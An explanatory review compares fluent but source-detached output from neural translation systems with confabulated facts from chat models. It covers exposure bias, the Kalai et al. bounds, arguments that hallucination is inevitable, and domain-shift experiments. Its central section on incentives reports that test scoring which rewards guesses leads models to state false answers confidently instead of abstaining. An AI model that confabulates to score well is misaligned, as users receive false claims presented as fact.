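# Hallucination in neural machine translation and confabulation in large language models: one failure or two?

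## The two failures and the systems that produce them

Researchers who study language-generating software use "hallucination" as an umbrella term for fluent output that lacks support, whether in the material the system had to work from or in the facts of the world. Neural machine translation systems, which took over automatic translation in the second half of the 2010s, sometimes produce a well-formed sentence unrelated to the one they were given to translate. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes confidently give false details, such as a birthday or a book title. A remedy for one failure is worth trying on the other if the two share causes, but may well be a waste of effort if they share only a name.

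### Two examples

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on medical text and tested it on other kinds of text. It translated "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to the deniers") as "Do not drive or use machines." The output is correct English and would suit the leaflet for a sleeping pill, but only "Do not" matches anything in the German. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, had already reported the same kind of error with the same medical training data. Given "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"), their system produced a statement about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment, including a cross-reference to section 5.2.

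In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chat models for the title of first author Adam Kalai's dissertation, and they reported the answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek's R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the models searched the web.

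Newer models did much the same six months later. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them gave the correct answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain.

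The leaflet sentence is a *detached output*, fluent text whose content has little or no relation to the source. The *source* is the input an output should be faithful to, such as a sentence to translate, an image, a recording or a document. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) described such translations as "completely untethered from the source material". Translation systems also produce *oscillatory output*, inadequate text that repeats the same words or phrases.

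The false dissertation title is a *confabulation*, a specific false claim that a model states as fact when it lacks the knowledge needed or fails to use it. Some authors define the term more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) limits it to answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that are arbitrary or incompatible with one another when the question is repeated. One case reported by Kalai and colleagues meets even this definition. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

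### How a translation system writes

The usual neural translator has two parts. Lecturers at Linköping University (2024) define them compactly: an encoder, which is a neural network that produces a representation of the source sentence, and a decoder, which is a language model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. (In practice the units are often pieces of words, but nothing here depends on that.) The decoder's probabilities depend on two things, the encoder's representation of the source and the words that the decoder has already written. The system picks a word, appends it, feeds it back in as input and repeats the step until it reaches an end marker. The probability of a whole translation is therefore a product:

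P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

Every factor after the first depends on the words the system has already produced. If the translation begins "Do not", the third word depends on both the German and those two words, and a system that has learned English from medicine leaflets will assign much higher probability to some continuations than to others. Müller and colleagues therefore describe a neural translator as a language model of the target language, conditioned on a representation of the source. Older statistical systems had an explicit mechanism to ensure that the output covered every part of the source sentence, but neural systems do not. When the representation of an unfamiliar sentence is unlike any seen in training, the decoder can in effect ignore it.

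Developers train these systems on source sentences paired with human translations. The system must predict each word of the translation from the source and the correct preceding words, even if it would have chosen different ones. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces this method, called *teacher forcing*, to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. The training procedure penalizes the system by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each correct word, summed over the sentence.

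When the system is in use, it has no human translation to supply the correct preceding words, so it continues from its own, which may be wrong. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias* and warned that errors would quickly accumulate. A system trained by teacher forcing has not practised returning to the source text after producing a wrong word.

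The mismatch is hard to remove. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed choosing at random, at every step of training, whether the system sees the true previous word or one of its own, and using its own words more often as training goes on. But the target sentence stays fixed, so the next target word may not fit what the system has written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the system has so far written "I took a walk", so it is then trained to write "walk" a second time.

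How the system picks each word also matters. The simplest method, greedy search, takes the most probable word at every step. This can miss the most probable sentence, because a slightly less likely word may lead to a much better continuation. *Beam search* keeps several partial translations. At each step it extends all of them by a word and keeps the best few, and the number kept is the beam size. A wider beam takes more computation and finds sentences to which the system assigns a higher total probability. If the system assigns high probability to a leaflet sentence unrelated to the source, a wider beam is more likely to find that too, and Wang and Sennrich did see hallucinations increase with beam size.

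Both translation examples arose under *domain shift*, the use of a model on text unlike its training text. Müller and colleagues trained on medical documents and tested on software text, the Koran, law and film subtitles. One author then judged random samples of 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. On medical text, 2% of the neural translations were inadequate yet at least partly fluent. On the other domains the figure averaged 35%. A statistical system with the same training data averaged only 4% there. More than half of its out-of-domain output was inadequate, but usually so broken that a reader could see something had gone wrong. The 35% rests on one person's judgment and includes every fluent mistranslation that this judge found inadequate, so output strictly detached from the source is presumably rarer.

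The failure still occurs but is uncommon where training data is plentiful. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) treats it as well known but atypical. It trained small "student" systems on the output of a larger "teacher". For English–Bambara, where the teacher was particularly poor, giving the student more of the teacher's alternative translations produced more hallucinations.

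### How a chat model answers

A chat model also generates text word by word, and its probabilities multiply in the same way, but it usually has no separate encoder. It extends one running text made up of the user's question and its own answer.

Its training has two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This is teacher forcing again, and *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) identifies the same mismatch between training and use in large language models. According to the paper, the coin-flip remedy does not apply to language modelling, because inserting a model's own words into real text often makes the text ungrammatical or false, and the model would then learn from those errors.

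A pretrained model can continue text plausibly, but that alone does not make it an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that there are limits to what one can expect of a model trained only to predict the next word. *Post-training* is further training that makes the model more helpful and better at following instructions. In *Post-training*, Mueller and Gao (2026) distinguish instruction tuning, in which the model learns from data covering many language tasks, from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from experience instead of copying. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

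Ranzato and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning in 2015 because it trains a system on its own output and so avoids exposure bias. Current chat models have had a lot of this training, while the medical translation model had none before it produced its leaflet sentence. Anyone who uses exposure bias to explain confabulation therefore has to explain why the problem would persist after such training. It might persist because the scores used in post-training reward many things besides recovery from a wrong word.

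Chat models can also *abstain*, that is, decline to answer or say "I don't know", which ordinary translation systems cannot do. Every source in a translation system's training data comes with a translation, so the data contains no case where the right output is no translation. Because a language model can abstain when uncertain, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable.

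### Where the right answer is

A system translating German into English is given a German sentence that contains everything the English one should express. The question about the title of Kalai's dissertation, by contrast, is a *closed-book question*, which a language model must answer from what it learned in training, without a document or search to consult. If the model has the title at all, it is in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

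Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) formalize this difference in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They argue that anyone who calls an output a hallucination has assumed three things: a reference that determines what is true, a view that determines how much of the reference the model can see, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources of information. For a summary, the reference is the document, and the model sees all of it. For a question such as who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the real world, and the view is empty. The correct answer is Jon Fosse, so a model that answers Haruki Murakami contradicts a reference it could not consult.

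A translation system also needs stored knowledge, such as the meaning of "Ableugner", so the contrast is not clean-cut. In the Müller study, 18 to 20% of the words in the software, Koran and subtitle test sets never occurred in the medical training data, compared with about 2% for the medical test set. Unknown words cannot fully explain the poor translations, since the software text had slightly more of them than the Koran text and was translated far better. But when the same researchers trained a system on all five domains, its average score on the four non-medical ones rose from 11.7 to 35.4 on BLEU, a scale to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. They did not count hallucinations in that system, so the gain shows only an improvement in overall quality. It still suggests that missing knowledge plays some part in translation failures.

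A chat model working from a document, whether the user pasted it in or a search tool retrieved it, falls between the two. Like a translation model, it has a source, but it also has stored knowledge that may disagree with that source. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would count that answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on factual questions would count it as correct. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that large pretrained models favour their stored knowledge over the input. The result can resemble a translation model's neglect of its source, except that the chat model has replaced the source with real, relevant knowledge.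 The case is useful for research because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the document.

The survey also drew a distinction, repeated in much later work, between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, and *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. For a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday", the translation "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is intrinsic, and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is extrinsic. By this definition, an extrinsic hallucination may be true.

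The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not match the two failures, partly because authors have changed what the terms mean. For Kalai and colleagues, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt, as when a model miscounts the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". Extrinsic ones contradict the training data or external reality, so "extrinsic" no longer means merely unsupported. The invented dissertation title is extrinsic in this sense. But Ji and colleagues observed that work on question answering mostly treats world knowledge as the source, and with that source the same title is intrinsic because it contradicts world knowledge.

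Definitions of hallucination have also widened in translation research, now that general-purpose language models do much of the translating. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the translation instruction as a hallucination, including output in the wrong language and a refusal to translate. In closed-book question answering, by contrast, refusing to answer is a way to avoid hallucinating. Any comparison of hallucination rates between the two fields therefore has to start by checking what each field counted.

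### Candidate causes, and what would show that they are shared

Four explanations run through the research on both failures.

- Exposure bias: a system that has trained only on correct preceding words goes astray after its own first mistake and does not find its way back.
- A decoder that ignores the source: the words already written determine the next word so strongly that the source hardly affects it.
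- Missing knowledge: the training data lacked the fact or the word, or contained it too rarely for the model to reproduce it reliably.
- Incentives to guess: tests and training rewards give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a guess can only help.

These can operate together, and some of them are hard to separate. Missing knowledge may not explain the dissertation error, because titles of publications tend to appear in many places, such as personal pages, reference lists and publication servers. The *Nature* article also notes this, and suggests that models invent references because a neural network stores such facts less reliably than a database filled from the same training data would. If so, the title may have been in the training text but unavailable when the question was asked.

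If the two failures share one of these causes, three predictions follow that researchers can check. The first is that the same intervention should change both. If exposure bias drives both, a training method that removes it should reduce both detached translations and false answers to closed-book questions. Some interventions, however, could reduce both without showing that they share a cause. A filter that blocks any output the system is unsure of could do this without changing whatever produces the errors. Liu and colleagues make a related point about an agent that acts on a web page but whose internal representation of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to proceed and so avoid a false statement, but it still fails the task. Other interventions suit only one of the failures. Retrieval helps with factual questions because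 it supplies the missing facts, whereas a translation system has the full source text from the start.

Another prediction is that the same internal signs accompany both failures. Researchers can estimate the *source contribution*, the share of a translation model's prediction that an attribution method assigns to the source rather than to the words already written. An unusually low share during detached output would suggest that the decoder is ignoring its source. This measurement has no exact counterpart for closed-book questions, because the prompt contains no answer to be faithful to, so researchers have to choose a substitute. A sign that appears in both failures may also reflect only uncertainty, which can have many causes.

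The last is that both failures respond alike to more data and larger models. Nearly every kind of error becomes less common with more training data, so a decline in both would be weak evidence of a shared cause. Better evidence would come from the kinds of data that help and the errors that remain. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often in the training data, such as Einstein's birthday. If scale nearly eliminated detached translations but confabulation about rarely mentioned people persisted, the two failures would have to differ in at least part of their cause.

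A common definition cannot settle whether these are one failure or two. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a reference world that shows in the output, which covers both failures. But they say they aim to establish what counts as a hallucination, as a complement to work on why hallucinations occur. They also consider the objection that a unified account is useless because summaries, factual answers and agents each need their own engineering. They reply that a common framework helps to predict which remedies will work where. Whether it does so for these two failures is an empirical question.

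To be useful, a shared cause must also distinguish the inputs on which a system fails from those on which it succeeds, and it must do so correctly for both the medical translator and the chat model. Both systems learned to predict text and write one word at a time, but these facts don't explain why they fail on some inputs and not others. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues remark, and the same training produced every correct translation and answer these systems have given.

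## What mathematical accounts predict

Theorems about hallucination assume a simplified version of training or grading and show how often errors must or can occur in it. Nearly all the recent ones concern chat models and false statements of fact. They apply to translation only if their assumptions also hold for a system that is given a source sentence to translate.

### Errors as misclassification

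Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct statement with the easier task of recognizing one. They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume, unrealistically, that the training data contains no errors. If a model still errs after training on such data, bad data cannot be the whole explanation. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

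A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors under these conditions, and neither does one that recites training examples at random, so no one can prove that every model errs. Kalai and colleagues instead tie the error rate to a second problem, which they call Is-It-Valid (IIV). A classifier sees one text at a time and labels it valid or erroneous. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.

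A language model can do this job because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and erroneous otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of texts that this classifier gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives the texts above the threshold and the total probability those texts have in the training distribution.

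The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. When the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share m of the training distribution, those texts are m/2 of the test. If δ is small, the model also puts about m of its probability on texts below the threshold. At most |V| of those texts are valid, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that probability falls on errors.

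A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is slightly below that, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

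In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the bound against three models that never err. The first is a perfect copy of the training distribution. It is also a nearly perfect classifier, so the bound is close to zero. The second always answers "I don't know". Used as a classifier, it rejects almost every other valid text, which pushes 2 · err_iiv towards 1, but its δ is also close to 1 and cancels this. The third picks valid texts uniformly at random, so its δ is zero and its classifier makes no mistakes. Calibration alone therefore does not force a model to err, but a calibrated model that cannot tell valid texts from invalid ones must err.

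Pretraining tends to make δ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, and rescale so that everything sums to 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s, at s = 1, has size δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss, so an easy improvement remains. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore describes the *base model*, the model after pretraining, and post-training can break the condition the bound depends on.

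To cover questions, they draw prompts c from a fixed distribution and give each prompt its own valid responses V_c and erroneous responses E_c:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The maximum and minimum are taken over all prompts, so a single yes/no question, which has only one possible error, makes this version useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

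### Facts without a pattern

The bound is strongest where classification is hardest, which is where facts follow no pattern. In the "arbitrary facts" setting of Kalai and colleagues, every question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a list of candidates and independently of all the others. Knowing other people's birthdays, for example, does not help predict a new one. A training example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", which always counts as valid.

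A count of the training data gives an estimate of what it leaves out. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation would be new by the share of past observations that had occurred only once. If many facts turned up once, many more probably never turned up at all. For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

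err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The central step of the proof is to treat the answers to unseen questions as if chance picked them after training ended, which is valid because those answers had no influence on training. On those questions the classifier can then do no better than a coin flip, so its average error there is 1/2. The earlier bound multiplies this error by 2, which gives an error rate as large as the missing share of the data.

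For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the bound depends heavily on the amount of data:

| Training examples (N) | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Bound on err, before δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.903 | −0.708 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.180 |

With 10,000 examples, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is negative, so it rules nothing out. The bound becomes positive at about 330,000 examples. With 100 million, a calibrated base model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, which here is 20.1%. The lowest error rate that calibration allows is therefore close to the singleton rate. The paper's shorthand, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, leaves out the correction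 terms.

The algorithm behind the upper bound memorizes every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise guesses at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training data therefore does not prevent hallucination, because a calibrated model also reproduces how often people answer. Where the singleton rate is near zero, as with capital cities, the lower bound is uninformative, and models rarely get capitals wrong in practice.

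Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They use an older framework by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which has no prompts, and define *innovation* as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If the data is all true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. With high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, provided that true statements are rare among possible ones and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A calibrated model has to innovate when the data leaves out enough, but giving up calibration does not prevent hallucination if the model still innovates. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's lower bound became uninformative for a large enough training set, so it did not rule out solving the problem with more data. Das and Srivastava show that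 more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

### When the prompt is a sentence to translate

Kalai and colleagues say their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, presents the argument as one about next-word pretraining, but uses the phrase to mean only that a text's probability is a product of word probabilities, which is also true of a translation model. Their 2025 paper never discusses translation, but translation fits the form of the version with prompts. The prompt is the source sentence, V_c holds its acceptable translations, and E_c holds other plausible outputs. Translation models also train on the logarithmic loss, so δ should be small on text like their training data.

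The bound's prediction then depends on which outputs count as plausible. To include detached outputs, E_c has to contain fluent English sentences on any subject. Half of the classification test then consists almost entirely of random English sentences unrelated to the German. These are easy to tell from a real translation, and with so many possible errors the threshold 1/|E_c| is so low that a real translation's probability should exceed it. The classifier therefore makes few mistakes, and the bound is close to zero. If E_c contains only near misses, such as a wrong tense or number, classification is harder and the bound may be substantial, but it then applies only to near misses. On familiar text, neither choice of E_c creates statistical pressure towards detached output.

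The arbitrary-facts theorem fits translation even less well. Most sentences in a translation corpus occur only once, so the singleton rate for whole sentences would be close to 1. If translations were arbitrary, a system would fail on nearly every new sentence. Yet the medical system of Müller and colleagues rarely produced fluent mistranslations of new medical sentences. The source sentence determines the content, and the system can build the translation from words and patterns in its training data. Das and Srivastava's result does not carry over to translation for the same reason. A translator almost always produces new sentences, but unseen English sentences are not equally likely to be right, because only a few of them match the German source.

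The meanings of single words are closer to arbitrary facts, since the form of "Hund" doesn't reveal that it means "dog". A system may well mistranslate a word that appeared only once in its training data. The predicted error is a wrong word in an otherwise faithful sentence, which is a much milder failure than the leaflet sentence about driving and machines.

Kalai and colleagues list other sources of error, some of which suit translation better. One is a model that represents its task poorly. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s, which predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after either prompt, and likewise "his mind". Averaged over the two prompts, it is wrong at least half the time.

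A translation model whose encoder has lost the source would be in the same position. Suppose k unfamiliar sentences end up with practically the same internal representation, and no translation is right for more than one of them. The decoder then gives any translation practically the same probability whichever of the k sentences it receives. Its chances of being right on the k sentences add up to at most about 1, so its average error rate is at least about 1 − 1/k, or 90% for ten sentences. This formalizes the idea of a decoder that ignores its source. If the representation carries no information about the sentence, the prediction with the lowest training loss is a typical sentence from the training text, so the decoder would probably write one. For a medical system, that may be a line from a leaflet. Why the encoder would merge the sentences remains unexplained.

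Poor representation also occurs in chat models. DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K. The false dissertation title may be another case, if the network stored the true title unreliably. The term "poor model" covers both failures but doesn't identify a common mechanism, because the translator has lost its user's input while the chat model has lost, or never learned, a fact from training.

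Distribution shift is also on the list, and it describes the medical translator's situation exactly. The example for chat models is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which a model may get wrong because such questions are unlikely in its training data. But the list includes no theorem for this factor. The proofs assume that test prompts come from the training distribution, and Kalai and colleagues remark only that errors may be more frequent when they do not. Nothing keeps δ small on unfamiliar text, so a lower bound that subtracts δ becomes weak where detached outputs are most common.

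Errors in the training data, such as repeated misconceptions for language models and mismatched sentence pairs for translation systems, can affect both too. Again there is no formal treatment, so how much these errors matter has to be measured by experiment. The last factor, computational hardness, applies to requests such as decrypting a message without the key and has little to do with ordinary translation.

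Even where the reduction applies, it treats all errors alike. A translation with one wrong number and an unrelated sentence from a sleeping-pill leaflet both belong to E_c. The theorem gives only a minimum total error rate, so it cannot explain why an output would be unrelated to its source.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The argument also covers what happens after pretraining. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model assigns probability q to an answer being right, giving that answer has an expected score of q, while abstaining scores 0. One of the finitely many possible answers must be right, so at least one has q above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small q is. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365. The same reasoning applies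 to any test-taker, including a model that has searched the web and found nothing useful.

A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q)L

which is positive only when q > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a mistake because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the correct figure of 3. With a penalty of 3, a random birthday guess has an expected score of about −2.99. Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for errors creates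 the same incentive.

The proof shows which answer maximizes a score. Only audits and experiments can establish whether popular tests grade this way and whether models respond to the incentive. The argument does not apply to older translation systems, which could not abstain, so an incentive to guess cannot have caused the leaflet sentence. It could, however, affect a post-trained chat model used for translation.

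### How one wrong word can lead to many

Exposure bias has its own mathematics, which comes from *imitation learning*, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert's actions. Let ε be the chance that a system picks a wrong word when all the words before it are correct, and let T be the length of the output. In the worst case the system never recovers, so every word after the first mistake is wrong too. The first mistake falls on word t with probability at most ε, and it spoils at most T − t + 1 words. Adding this up over all positions gives

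expected wrong words ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

If a system makes mistakes at the same rate ε after its own errors as after correct text, the expected number of wrong words in an output of length T is at most εT. When its own errors make further mistakes more likely, that number can be of order εT².

If ε = 0.01, or one mistake per hundred words, a system that recovers gets 0.2 words wrong on average in a 20-word sentence, while one that never recovers may average up to 2.1. In a 40-word sentence, the first figure doubles to 0.4 and the second nearly quadruples to 8.2.

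The squared figure is an upper bound, and errors grow at that rate only if the system cannot recover from a mistake. This is a strong assumption for translation, because the decoder can still use the source at every step to recover after a wrong word. Errors can accumulate as in the worst case only if the words already written influence the decoder more than the source does. The exposure-bias account of detached output therefore also depends on the account in which the decoder ignores its source.

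The calculation also assumes that every position has a correct next word, whatever came before. When a learner copies a driver, the driver can show how to steer back from the edge of the road. Training on such corrections is the standard way to get from εT² towards εT, but a fixed human translation doesn't show how to continue after a mistake.

Wang and Sennrich's leaflet sentence, "Do not drive or use machines", shows how much the bound leaves unexplained. Exposure bias cannot account for the first wrong word, "drive", because the words before it are correct. Something else, most likely the unfamiliar kind of text, had raised ε. Exposure bias can explain only why the system then continued with "machines" instead of returning to the deniers in the source.

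When a short closed-book answer is just a date, T is 1 or 2, and the two formulas give the same or nearly the same result. Compounding could matter in a long biography, where one invented employer may lead to an invented city and an invented award. If exposure bias were a main cause of confabulation, false claims should become more frequent further into an answer, and one-word answers should be wrong less often. The birthday examples are hard to reconcile with the second prediction. Researchers have tested directly for compounding in language models.

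### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) takes a separate approach that uses no statistics. It uses the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper lists every model in a class, at every stage of its training, as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and every possible input as s0, s1, s2 and so on. It then defines a "ground truth", a function that assigns one correct output to each input. The correct output for s0 differs from h0's output, the correct output for s1 differs from h1's output, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. In a stronger version, the correct output for each input differs from the outputs of all models up to that point in the list, so h_k is wrong on s_k and every later input, and therefore on infinitely many inputs.

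The proof is valid, but it defines the ground truth after the models and in terms of them. It therefore shows that no single training procedure succeeds for every conceivable truth. It does not show that a model must fail on the facts people actually ask about. For any one computable truth, the program that computes it gets everything right.

The definition of hallucination matters even more. Xu and colleagues count every output except the one correct output as a hallucination, so a model that answers "I don't know" hallucinates unless that is the designated output. Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This program never states a falsehood, but it hallucinates on nearly every input under Xu and colleagues' definition. Both results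 can be true because the first is about answering everything correctly, while the second is about never answering falsely. Only the second is about confabulation. Kalai and colleagues add that, under their own theorem, a model that does not err must be miscalibrated, and they regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the claim that hallucination is inevitable and extend it to undecidable problems. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a model got only finitely many cases wrong, someone could patch those cases by hand and obtain such a program, so the model must be wrong on infinitely many. The theorem allows only two outputs, "stops" and "does not stop". They acknowledge in the surrounding text that a model could refuse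 to answer, and treat refusal as a sign of incompleteness. Their diagonalization proof of infinitely many failures contains an error. They pick the model for input k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model comes up only once. The construction by Xu and colleagues does not have this flaw.

A model can fail on infinitely many prompts and still fail rarely in practice. If it failed only on prompts longer than a billion words, for example, no user would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result but deny that it explains the practical problems of language models. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) ties inevitability to an assumption about the world in which the model works.

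The reply from abstention faces a more serious difficulty because it requires a way to determine when the model should abstain. The database program can do this because it has room for all its facts and can check whether a question is among them. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model with limited memory that must distinguish a finite set of random facts from a much larger number of plausible non-facts. The training data is perfect, and anything outside the known facts counts as false, so every question is answerable in principle.

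Guo and Li prove that, under the logarithmic loss, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to every fact and giving each non-fact either no confidence or the same high confidence as a fact. Its errors are therefore confident false claims. Reducing these errors takes more memory. As facts become rare among plausible claims, a model that must accept every fact but may accept a share a of the false claims needs log₂(1/a) bits of memory per fact. That is 6.6 bits to accept 1% of falsehoods, about 10 bits for 0.1%, and one more bit each time the rate is halved. Instead of using more memory, the model can reject more facts, which means refusing more questions it could have answered. Guo and Li observed the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

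This explains confabulation about facts that were in the training data, which the singleton rate cannot explain. It also qualifies the claim that abstention makes hallucination avoidable. A model can avoid all false claims, but if its memory is limited, it may have to refuse many questions whose answers it once saw. The theory predicts much less for translation. A translation model needs memory for vocabulary and grammar, and too little could produce confidently wrong words, but it does not have to remember that the sentence was about deniers, because the source sentence is in its input.

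## Experiments on training translation systems

Between 2017 and 2021, several groups ran experiments to find out why translation systems produce output detached from the source text. They changed one factor, such as the kind of text, the training method or the errors in the training data, and counted how often the system failed. Such a comparison is better evidence about causes than a theorem or a single striking mistranslation, provided that the change affects only that factor.

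### Unfamiliar text and scarce data

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained five German–English neural systems, one each on law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles, and tested every system on all five kinds of text. For comparison, they built statistical systems from the same data. Koehn (2022) reprinted the full grid of BLEU scores in his lecture slides, *Machine Translation*. The neural system scored below the statistical one in 17 of the 20 tests on a kind of text absent from its training. On law, for example, the neural system trained on medicine scored 3.9 and the statistical one scored 10.2.

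The systems also translated a subtitle, "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"). The software system wrote "Switches to paused", the Koran system wrote "Take heed of your own souls", and the medical system produced the title of a work programme for 2002. Systems trained on subtitles, or on all five collections together, translated it correctly, so the sentence itself is not hard. The statistical medical system wrote "Schaue by dich around", which is useless, but readers can tell from the leftover German words that the translation failed.

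Training on too little data can also produce output detached from the source. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on portions of a collection of 385.7 million English words. With the smallest portion, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the statistical one 16.4. The neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" as a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With somewhat more data, its translation included the words for "strategy" and "election", and with still more, the whole sentence became respectable. The neural system overtook the statistical one at about 24 million words.

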